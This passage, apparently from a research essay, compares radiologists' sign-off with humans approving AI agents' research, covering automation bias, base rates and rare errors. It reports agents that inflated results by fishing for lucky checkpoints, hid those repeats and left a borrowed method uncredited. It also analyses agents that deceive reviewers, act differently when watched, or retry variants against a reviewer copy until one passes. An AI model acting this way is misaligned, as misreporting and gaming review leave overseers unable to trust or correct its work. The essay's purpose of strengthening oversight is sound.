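Reading the output carefully does not fully replace seeing how the agent produced it. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had a coding agent build a scene with a house, a few trees and one or two cars in the 3D graphics program Blender. A person looked only at the finished picture, not at the code, and told the agent what was wrong. A run succeeded if all the objects were present, stood on the ground, had plausible sizes and did not overlap.

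Three groups of ten runs used increasingly detailed instructions, and none of the thirty runs succeeded. In the clearest example, the agent had instructions to check for collisions with every object in the scene, and its code counted the ground as an object. Any tree standing on the ground then registered as a collision, so the program ran out of time before it had placed the trees and cars. In the picture, this looked like missing objects. When the evaluator pointed that out, the agent rearranged its code and the objects appeared, but it had now left the house out of the collision checks, and things overlapped. When the evaluator complained about the overlap, the agent put everything back into the checks, and the original failure returned.

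One added instruction, to leave the ground out of the collision checks, ended the cycle. In three new tests, the agent then produced a correct scene within three rounds. Wang and Wang conclude that the agent could write the code well enough, but that the evaluator's feedback lacked the information needed to fix it. Many faults in the code lead to the same picture, so a person who sees only the picture can say what is wrong with it but not which fault caused the problem.

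This was one task with one evaluator and one family of models. The helpful instruction also came from people who already knew the cause, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary reviewer with access to the code would have found it. Even when a reviewer finds the fault, the agent may need more than its location. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested different kinds of error message on two small models playing text-based games. Messages that gave the location of the failure, the value that caused it and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 42 to 44 percentage points. Messages with only the location and the value helped very little.

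The faults in the Blender scenes were visible, so a signer could reject a scene in which a car overlapped a house without diagnosing or repairing the fault. Many faults in research are not visible. If some of the test data leak into training, the score goes up, and a signer who reads the paper sees a strong result and no sign that anything is wrong.

### How long one check takes

A careful check also takes far less time for a mammogram than for automated AI research. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in a 2026 experiment, British screening readers took a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram on which the software had marked nothing and 34 seconds on one with four or more marks. According to *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, the British programme requires each reader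 to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At 25 seconds each, 5,000 would take about 35 hours. Readings may well take longer in a clinic than in an experiment, and a CT scan with hundreds of images certainly takes longer, but an independent second opinion on a mammogram is cheap enough that many countries pay for one for every woman screened.

Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on the question and "days on the review" to evaluate two agent-written papers, and they say this is why they could study only two. At 25 seconds each, a radiologist could read about 1,150 mammograms in one eight-hour day. Ordinary peer review takes less time but covers less, since NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments and does not expect them to verify every line.

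A careful reader would struggle to keep up with the papers that agents can produce. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that tries to improve on an existing paper, taking 2.5 days on average. If a proper review of each result takes two working days, one copy of the system running around the clock would finish nearly three papers a week and need more than one full-time reviewer.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the same imbalance across science. Agents can easily produce many hypotheses, but testing them remains slow and expensive. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the company's Co-Scientist agent, says in the essay that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and that catching it can take a scientist with deep expertise. The essay opens with the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs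 spreads antibiotic resistance. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first among five. Penadés could recognize it as right because his team had already done the work. If nobody had answered the question, the laboratory would have had to start testing the five candidates.

Google DeepMind treats mathematics and computer science as partial exceptions, because a computer can do much of the checking. This is relevant to AI research, which is mostly done on computers and doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. But only some of its claims have a proof that a program can verify. Thang Luong, who leads one of the company's proof-writing projects, expects "proof indigestion" even in mathematics, as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

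### Automation bias among radiologists

Access to the evidence helps only if the signer uses it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own check would have contradicted it. The best-known demonstration in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

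| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, although they could see the images the whole time.

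The numbers don't apply directly to a hospital. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than software in clinical use makes. The table also compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with others that had wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions.

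A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include that comparison. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and left unmarked. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it. The readers' eyes also rested on fewer points per second in these images when they used the software.

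There were also 14 mammograms without cancer on which the software had wrongly marked something. Readers did better on these with AI than without, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows one of these mammograms, for which six of the ten readers wanted to call the patient back when reading alone, but only two did with AI. The software had scored its three marks on this image at 35 or less out of 100, which may have reassured some readers. So the readers were misled by missing marks rather than wrong ones. Most of this evidence comes from a small, deliberately difficult set of cases, and everyone read without AI first, but the result matters for research because an agent's report can also omit a problem.

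Other studies suggest that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the reader and the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. When the software wrongly marked a normal vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, although the figures imply that there were only three of them. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, AI raised readers' overall accuracy on 150 mammograms. Readers also looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is worthwhile when the software marks the right place.

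*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, and they switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 0.2% of observations. But that percentage includes the many observations in which the AI was right, while the radiologists' results in the table cover only wrong suggestions. If very experienced radiologists lose 37 percentage points of accuracy when a suggestion is wrong, and 2% of suggestions are wrong, their overall accuracy drops by only about 0.7 points. The overall loss can therefore be small even if people are very easily misled on the rare occasions when the software fails, which is when the signature is supposed to help.

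### Whether the bias should be stronger in research

None of these experiments involved people approving research, so we have to infer the answer from what seems to drive the effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which automation bias grew as the machine's answer became more complex to verify. On that basis, the bias should be considerably stronger for a study that takes days to check than for a mark on a mammogram.

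*Augmentation or erosion?* offers a similar explanation for a puzzling result in medicine. In a randomized trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a physician checking a diagnosis in fluent prose has to redo much of the reasoning, and so may be unable to tell when to believe the model. The trial didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a research report is much more like the written diagnosis than the marked spot.

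Warning people may not be enough. The same review describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Half received advice from a language model, with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not remove the problem, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had it.

A research signer also lacks the unaided reading that made the drop from 71% to 39% measurable. A radiologist who reads a mammogram without the software's marks forms an opinion that the marks can then contradict, but a signer who first sees a research question in the agent's report has no earlier opinion. Accepting the agent's error may not strictly count as automation bias, because the signer has no check of their own to override, but the error still gets through and the signer has less reason to notice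 it.

The graders in the shadow evaluations had already formed an opinion from their own work on the questions, and the agents' papers did not persuade them otherwise. But the faults in those papers were so obvious that we can't tell how the graders would have handled a good-looking paper with a single serious mistake.

The effect may also be weaker in research for some reasons. A signer can take a week over a decision that a radiologist makes in half a minute, and researchers are used to criticizing each other's work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface, and Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to it. The problem is also not entirely new. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in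 which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A professor who signs off on a student's paper faces some of the same risk, but can usually question the student over months of work and has fewer than 150 students to supervise. On balance, the bias is probably stronger in agent-run research, though nobody can yet say by how much.

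### Running the study again

A research signer who doubts a computational result can nearly repeat the study with one thing changed, by running the code again, changing a setting or ordering a new experiment. This is a large advantage over a radiologist, who can order another scan but can't go back and see the same patient on the same day with one thing changed.

Rerunning an experiment often takes little computing. Four repeats of one of Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs, with new seeds, would take two hours of computing and would show whether the winning score was luck. Changing a setting can reveal more. For example, if a program still predicts the test answers well after someone has shuffled the answers in its training data, it must be getting them from somewhere it shouldn't.

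*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 36 conference papers. Agents ran the papers' code to regenerate 74 figures and 59 tables, and people compared every new plot with the published one. The commands took 6.34 hours, or about eleven minutes a paper. The audit led to 20 queries to the papers' authors. A person approved each query before it was sent, and the authors' answers and further checks settled all of them. Where the code ran successfully and within the computing budget, all the plots matched well. This kind of check is useful and costs far less than an expert review.

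It is also a narrower check, because a successful rerun confirms that the code produces the figure without showing whether the figure supports the claim. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, but the conclusions still did not follow from the evidence.

Some newer tools try to do part of the remaining checking. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a program that compares the claims in an agent-written paper with the code by reading and running it. *ScientistTwo* reruns the code to confirm the reported scores and also checks whether the paper describes the method accurately. Rerunning an experiment gives the signer a number that does not depend on a model's opinion, but if a language model decides whether a paragraph matches the code, the signer is again relying on a machine, though not the one that wrote the paper.

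The signer can test the conclusion itself with a new experiment that the agent did not prepare for. In the shadow evaluations, one agent tested its own work by comparing its method with a rival one on the same training budget, and the result overturned the main claim of its draft. A signer could have asked for that comparison without reading any of the trace, but would have had to know that the rival method existed and that a fair test needed equal budgets.

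The advantage also shrinks as the research gets more expensive. The agents in those evaluations used hundreds of hours of GPU time, so repeating everything would be expensive, but a lab could afford it. If the claim is about how a very large model behaves after months of training, the signer can test the finished model in new ways but probably can't have it trained again with one thing changed. That signer is in much the same position as the radiologist, who has no second copy of the patient.

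## How the frequency of errors changes what a signature means

Anyone who acts on a signed result needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. That depends on how well the signer checks and on how many of the results they check are bad. If a radiologist who reads mammograms and a researcher who approves agents' studies are equally good at spotting problems, but flawed studies are more common than cancers, a larger share of the researcher's approvals will be wrong.

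### From the base rate to the share of approved errors

Three quantities determine the result: the base rate (p), the signer's sensitivity (s) and the signer's specificity (c). A share p of all cases are bad. The signer catches a share s of these and misses the rest, so bad cases that the signer passes make up p(1 − s) of the total. The other 1 − p of cases are good, and the signer correctly passes a share c of them, which is (1 − p)c of the total. Adding the two gives everything the signer passes, so

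bad share of passed work = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

To pass a mammogram here means to report it as normal.

Suppose a signer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 1,000 mammograms, 5 of them from women with breast cancer. The signer catches 4 cancers, misses 1, and correctly clears about 945 of the 995 healthy women. About 1 in 946 normal reports, or 0.1%, is therefore wrong.

Suppose the same signer reviews 100 agent-run studies, 30 of them flawed. The signer catches 24 of the flawed studies and approves the other 6, along with 66 or 67 of the 70 sound ones. About 8% of the approved studies are therefore flawed, nearly 80 times the corresponding share among the mammograms, even though the signer is as accurate as before.

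The 30% base rate is only an illustration. The table shows what share of passed work is bad at other base rates and with worse and better signers, with specificity fixed at 95%.

| Base rate | Signer catches 50% | Signer catches 80% | Signer catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 34.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |

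A sensitivity of 80% is realistic for breast screening, since it is close to the figure for the AI arm of the Swedish trial. For research signers it is an assumption, and perhaps an optimistic one. When Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had a language model look for serious problems in agent-written papers, it was right in 51% of cases when given only the paper and 74% when also given the logs and code. If sensitivity and specificity both matched those figures, and 30% of studies were flawed, 13% of the studies approved with the logs and code would be flawed. With the paper alone it would be 29%, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the approval.

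A signer facing a 30% base rate would have to catch about 99.8% of flawed studies to bring their share of approved studies down to the 0.1% of the mammography example. Specificity matters much less to people who rely on the approvals. If it fell from 95% to 80%, the flawed share would rise only from 8.3% to 9.7%. The drop would mainly hurt researchers whose studies are sound, since the signer would reject 14 of those 70 studies instead of 3 or 4.

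Review is no less worthwhile where errors are common. The signer in the example catches 24 flawed studies in every 100, but only 4 cancers in every 1,000 mammograms. Rejections are also more often correct in research. About 87% of the studies this signer rejects are flawed, whereas only about 7% of the women called back have cancer. Radiology can tolerate so many false alarms because a callback leads to another test, and most women then learn that they are healthy. In research, the weak point is the approval, which other people rely on when they build on a study.

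Errors also accumulate in research, unlike in screening. One woman's mammogram doesn't affect the next woman's, but a study may rely on ten earlier studies. If each of the ten independently has an 8.3% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.917¹⁰, or about 58%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 1%.

### How often agents' research is wrong

Several recent tests measure how often agents' research goes wrong, but they count such different things that none of their figures can simply replace the illustrative 30%.

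Epoch AI, for example, has graded models on work that its own staff do. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Hong reports that in the November round, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

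In November, the best model lost 18% of the marks, and its work fell short of Epoch's standard for employees on every task. Neither figure measures the share of flawed studies, because a model can lose marks for a dull chart without getting anything wrong, and an article can fall short of what Epoch would publish even if its main conclusion is true. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a warning for labs that want to use models as reviewers.

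A test of machine learning research comes closer to what a signer would see. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two agents, one running on Fable 5 and the other on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch measured success against a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

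Both write-ups nevertheless reported inflated results. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was cheating, confusion or incoherence, but they concluded that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully.

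The problem persisted with newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data, and it did not credit the source. A signer who didn't know the earlier paper could have approved the result as a discovery.

The next table sets these results beside others from earlier in the comparison.

| Test | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
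| Hong, best model | 82% | Average marks on Epoch's tasks |
| Hong, all models | 0 of 6 | Models that met the employee standard on any task |
| Owen and Bye, two original agents | 2 of 2 | Write-ups with inflated results |
| Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues | 2 of 2 | Papers that expert graders clearly rejected |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | 2.4% of 1,601 | Runs excluded for cheating |

The lowest figure counts only cheating that Chen and colleagues detected, on tasks with a clear score and fixed rules. The papers that failed completely came from open-ended questions. Even if only 30% of such studies were flawed, there would be a 9% chance that both studies in a sample of two were flawed. Researchers also choose these open-ended questions because they are hard, so routine experiments probably go wrong less often.

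Error rates for single statements need even more care. Suppose that 1% of the statements in agents' reports are wrong, and that a report contains 100 statements. If the errors are independent, about 63% of reports contain at least one. The share of flawed studies could be far below 63%, because many errors will be harmless, such as an invented reference for a point that nobody disputes. It could also be far above 1%, because a single wrong statement about how the agent split its data can invalidate the main result. To estimate the share of flawed studies from the error rate for statements, someone has to work out which statements each study's conclusion depends on.

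The measured base rate of errors also depends on how thorough the checks are. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports three kinds of failure found by reviews that examined the work behind agent-written papers, and it warns against relying solely on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that reviews papers. A lab that measures its base rate with a superficial check will get too low a number and overestimate how reliable its approvals are.

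On this evidence, a 30% error rate is not an extreme assumption for open-ended studies by current agents. It may be much too high for experiments with a fixed score, strict rules and hidden tests. A signer who approves both kinds of work puts the same signature on results with very different error rates.

### Why people miss more when errors are rare

A signer's sensitivity changes with the base rate of errors, although the formula treats it as fixed. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) summarizes the best-known laboratory result, from an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%.

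People seem to miss rare targets for two main reasons. When they rarely find anything, they stop looking sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they more often never look at the target. They also want stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. This second change reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, so it is partly a change in caution and not simply a loss of skill. Wolfe (2016) reports in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that when targets become very common, people instead miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms.

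Those participants were not experts, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of whether radiologists do the same in real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms into the screening work of an American hospital. Fifty showed cancers that a biopsy had confirmed at the time or later, and fifty were from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Each case had an invented name and record. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

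Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the hospital's fourteen participating radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. Half of the cases they read this time contained cancer.

| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

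The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. So the signs were visible, at least to a reader who expected to see many cancers.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a patient's health is at stake. That is reasonable, but a clinic also has interruptions and other work waiting. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with one cancer per hundred cases would need thousands of mammograms. The result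 agrees with laboratory results on non-experts, so the low base rate is the most likely main cause, though perhaps not the only one.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), published the same year, found no such effect. In it, ten radiologists and ten novices looked for three kinds of lesion in 2,000 CT images of lungs, each visible for up to a second. A bulla, an air pocket that usually needs no treatment, appeared in 40% of the images, a hazy spot that can be an early cancer in 8%, and an obvious cancer in 2%. The radiologists did better on the rarer lesions, missing 4.3% of the bullae, 1.7% of the hazy spots and 1.5% of the cancers. The novices missed 6.7%, 8.7% and 11.5%, but the differences between these three rates were not statistically significant.

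Nakashima and colleagues give two explanations. Participants had to name the kind of lesion, and earlier work suggests that this makes people less likely to answer that nothing is there. The radiologists also knew from experience which lesions were dangerous and took more care over those. A further reason may be that half the images contained some lesion, so "nothing there" was not the usual answer the way it is in screening. The task was also easy, and radiologists often don't bother to report a single bulla even when they see one. The result suggests that experts can stay alert to a rare danger if they find something in many of the cases they read, but given these differences it doesn't refute the hospital experiment.

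If the effect carries over to research, it narrows the gap in reliability between the two signatures. Suppose the radiologist catches 70% of cancers, as in the hospital's ordinary work, and the researcher catches 88% of flawed studies because they are common. With the same base rates and specificity as before, about 0.16% of the normal reports would be for patients with cancer, and about 5% of the approved studies would be flawed. The research figure is still more than 30 times as high, because the researcher's greater alertness only partly offsets a base rate 60 times as high.

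The effect becomes more important as agents improve. In the laboratory figures, people missed about 35 targets per 1,000 trials at the highest base rate, 16 at the middle one and 3 at the lowest. They missed fewer targets when targets were rarer, even though they also caught a smaller share of them. As agents improve, signers should likewise approve fewer flawed studies but catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws. A lab that measured its signers' sensitivity when agents often failed would overestimate it once failures became rare.

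Automated checks before the signature have the same side effect. Suppose a program with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens the studies first, and a person with the same sensitivity and specificity reviews those that pass. Of the studies the person sees, 8.3% are flawed, instead of 30%. If the two make independent mistakes, only 1.9% of the approved studies are flawed, but if the lower base rate cuts the person's sensitivity to 60%, 3.7% are. The program is still clearly worth having, but it loses part of its benefit. Kunar also cites experiments in which a wrong mark from detection software did more harm when targets were rare, so the low-prevalence effect and automation bias can add to each other.

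### Common mistakes and rare corruption

A person who approves agents' research has to look for two kinds of problem that occur at very different rates. Honest mistakes, such as an unfair comparison or test data that leaked into training, may affect a large share of studies. Deliberate corruption, in which an agent spoils a result and hides that it did so, is presumably much rarer. A signer who is very good at finding mistakes could therefore miss almost all the corruption and still have a good overall record.

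Suppose 1,000 studies include 300 with honest mistakes and 2 that an agent has corrupted. A signer who catches 80% of both kinds has an overall sensitivity of 80%. If the signer catches 80% of the honest mistakes but never catches corruption, overall sensitivity falls only to 79.5%. No lab could detect that difference in practice, even though the two corrupted studies may matter most.

Practice on common mistakes may not prepare people to catch rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a related question with students who searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. The researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a letter and told participants afterwards where it had been. When all of the extra trials contained the same letter, participants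 got better at finding that letter in ordinary trials but no better at finding the other. When the other letter appeared in just a fifth of the extra trials, participants improved on it too, though less.

Eye-tracking in a further experiment suggested that this happened because practice changed where participants searched, not how thoroughly. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had practised on most, but examined no more shapes than before. If the same holds for research, someone who has caught fifty data leaks would get quicker at checking the places where data leak, but the corrupted part of a study may be elsewhere.

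Corruption is also harder to define in advance. A reviewer can keep a list of common mistakes, but an agent that wants to mislead can choose something that isn't on it. *How did I miss that?* reports experiments on why radiologists overlook findings they weren't mainly looking for. Participants searched for specific targets and for anything in a broad category at the same time. When both kinds were equally common, they missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the category targets. When the category targets were rarer, they missed 5% and 37.5%. Deliberate corruption is both vaguely defined and rare, and each of these made targets harder to find in the experiments.

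Expertise doesn't remove this problem. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to one scan, and only 4 radiologists reported it. He also reviews evidence that finding one abnormality makes people less likely to report a second in the same image. A signer who finds a minor mistake in a study and sends it back for correction may be less likely to notice what else is wrong with it.

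The lung experiment by Nakashima and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since its radiologists were best at finding the rare lesions that mattered most. A signer who takes sabotage seriously might likewise look harder for it. The laboratory study *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but frequency had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. Radiologists have also seen many cancers and learned what happens to the patients. Nakashima and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices who had only been told that rare targets were important still missed many of them. Most research signers are like those novices, because they have never knowingly seen a case of deliberate corruption.

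In all of these experiments, people looked for something in a picture, whereas a research signer reads text and code and judges whether an argument holds. The finding about where people look may therefore not carry over in detail. But a reviewer of a long trace also has to decide when to stop and how much evidence justifies an objection, and I would expect months of finding only honest mistakes to influence at least one of these decisions. I put more weight on the arithmetic point that a good record on common mistakes is almost no evidence about rare ones, because it doesn't depend on psychology.

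### Radiology's own rising error rates

Screening mammography has a low base rate because few women have breast cancer. When software drafts the whole report, the radiologist also has to check the draft, which can be wrong whether or not the patient is ill. The relevant base rate is then the share of drafts with an error, which can be far higher than the share of patients with cancer. In this respect, signing a drafted report resembles approving an agent's study much more than screening mammography does.

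RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* cites figures from Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, for four models that draft chest X-ray reports. Their hallucination rates ranged from 5% to 55%, and their shares of acceptable reports from 28% to 67%. A hallucination here is a statement about something the model never received, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that does not exist. Based on several published studies, Hong estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain an unsupported statement, but expects the problem to be solved very soon.

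A larger comparison suggests that one product may already have come close. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three thoracic radiologists rated reports by five models and the original reports by the hospital's radiologists, without knowing who or what had written each one. The table gives the share of ratings that found a serious problem.

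| Source of the report | Unacceptable miss that matters clinically | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% |

The hospital's radiologists did worse than the best model, so a high error rate in drafts does not necessarily mean that patients were safer before. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because a strike by junior doctors during part of the period increased the remaining radiologists' workload, and their reports had a median length of five words. AIRead was also more prone to false alarms. Measured against same-day CT scans, it found 78% of cases with cloudy areas in the lungs, compared with 61% for the radiologists, but it correctly cleared 71% of patients without them, compared with 85% for the radiologists.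 The company that makes AIRead is among the authors' affiliations.

The value of the signature therefore depends heavily on the software. If a radiologist caught 80% of the drafts with an unacceptable miss and passed 95% of the others, about 1% of the AIRead drafts passed unchanged would still contain such a miss, compared with about 14% of the Lingshu drafts. In practice, the radiologist may well catch fewer than 80% because of automation bias, although they can still check each draft against the original image.

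Better drafts still need attention, and they may make it harder to sustain. AIRead's hallucination rate is 0.3%, or about 3 reports in 1,000, close to the 3 or 4 cancers per 1,000 women that Wolfe gives for breast screening in North America. If radiologists react to invented statements as they do to rare cancers, they will overlook a larger share of AIRead's than of a worse model's. Far fewer invented statements would reach patients than with the worse model, but the radiologist's sign-off would contribute less to preventing them.

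## Errors that happen and errors shaped to pass review

Tumours don't change in response to what radiologists overlook, so a radiologist's detection rate in last year's test is usually a safe guide to this year's. Errors in agents' research can change in response to what signers overlook, because developers train agents on people's approval and an agent can try many versions of a result before anyone looks at one. The errors that reach a signer may therefore be those the signer is worst at catching, and a signer who caught 80% of flawed studies in last year's test may catch a smaller share this year.

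### Unrelated errors, selected errors and deception

An *unrelated error* is one that would have happened no matter who was going to check the work, such as an agent misreading a file and swapping two columns of data. A reviewer will catch some of these errors and miss others, but there is no reason to expect the mix of easy and hard ones to change. The catch rate measured on a fair sample therefore predicts the later rate, apart from chance and reviewers becoming less alert when errors become rare.

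A *selected error* is one that survives because it passes review, although nobody intends this. When a lab rewards an agent for work that reviewers approve, the agent loses reward only for mistakes they notice. Training then favours habits that lead to overlooked mistakes, even when the agent does not detect that its result is wrong. People do much the same when they analyze their data in several ways and publish the most convincing version.

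In *deliberate deception*, the agent acts to keep the reviewer from finding out what it did. Whether a language model can intend anything is debatable, but a more practical test is whether the agent behaves differently when it expects someone to look.

Selection can make a signer's measured sensitivity outdated even if the signer's skill doesn't change. Suppose 70 of 80 flawed studies have conspicuous flaws and 10 have subtle ones. The signer catches 90% of the conspicuous flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, or 64 of the 80, for a sensitivity of 80%. The lab then trains the agent on the signer's verdicts. If the agent learns to avoid 60 of the conspicuous flaws, 10 of each kind remain and the signer catches half of them. Sensitivity drops to 50%, but only 10 flawed studies get through instead of 16, so the lab is better off. If training instead turns conspicuous flaws into subtle ones until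 there are 40 of each, sensitivity also drops to 50%, but 40 flawed studies get through.

Deception makes the figure unreliable in a different way. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested will have a clean test record, however it behaves the rest of the time.

### Ten tries against a copy of the reviewer

Selection doesn't require any training if the agent can retry. Take a flawed study that a reviewer would pass 20% of the time. The agent writes ten variants, shows each one to a perfect copy of the reviewer, and submits one that the copy passes. The copy rejects all ten with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that the flawed study gets through is

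1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 studies were flawed, flawed studies made up about 8% of approvals when each study had one try at review. If every study gets ten tries, that share rises to about 28%, barely below the 30% that would result from approving everything.

This calculation assumes that every variant keeps the serious flaw, that the verdicts on the variants are independent, that the copy always agrees with the real reviewer, and that nobody limits the number of tries. The result is weaker when some of these assumptions fail.

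| Situation | Chance that the flawed study passes |
|---|---|
| One try | 20% |
| Ten variants, independent verdicts, perfect copy | 89% |
| Ten variants, independent verdicts, imperfect copy | 54% |
| Ten variants, half of all flaws impossible to disguise | 50% |
| Ten variants that always get the same verdict | 20% |

The imperfect copy in the table reproduces the reviewer's verdict half the time. Otherwise, it gives an unrelated verdict with the same 20% pass rate. In the row below, half of the flawed studies fail in every version, and the other half pass 40% of the time.

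Independence is the least realistic assumption, because variants of a study share most of their data and code, and a reviewer who has understood the flaw will reject them all. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected about fifteen drafts in a row. If each draft had had an independent 20% chance of passing, the probability of that would have been only about 3.5%. But an agent can also choose among reviewers, as those agents partly did when they relied on an outside tool's more favourable verdict.

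An agent also has no perfect copy of a human signer, but it may have a nearly perfect one if the signer relies heavily on an AI reviewer and the agent can run the same program. Detailed comments on a rejected study also give the agent some of the information a copy would provide.

Retrying does no harm when the check never passes a wrong result. Ding and colleagues give the example of AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers and accepts only candidates that are algebraically valid. The chance of accepting a wrong result stays at zero however many candidates it tries. The same is true of a proof checker, provided the formal statement is the right one. But if a check passes a wrong result once in 1,000 times, and its verdicts are independent, a wrong result has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 tries.

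### How far radiology is free of adversaries

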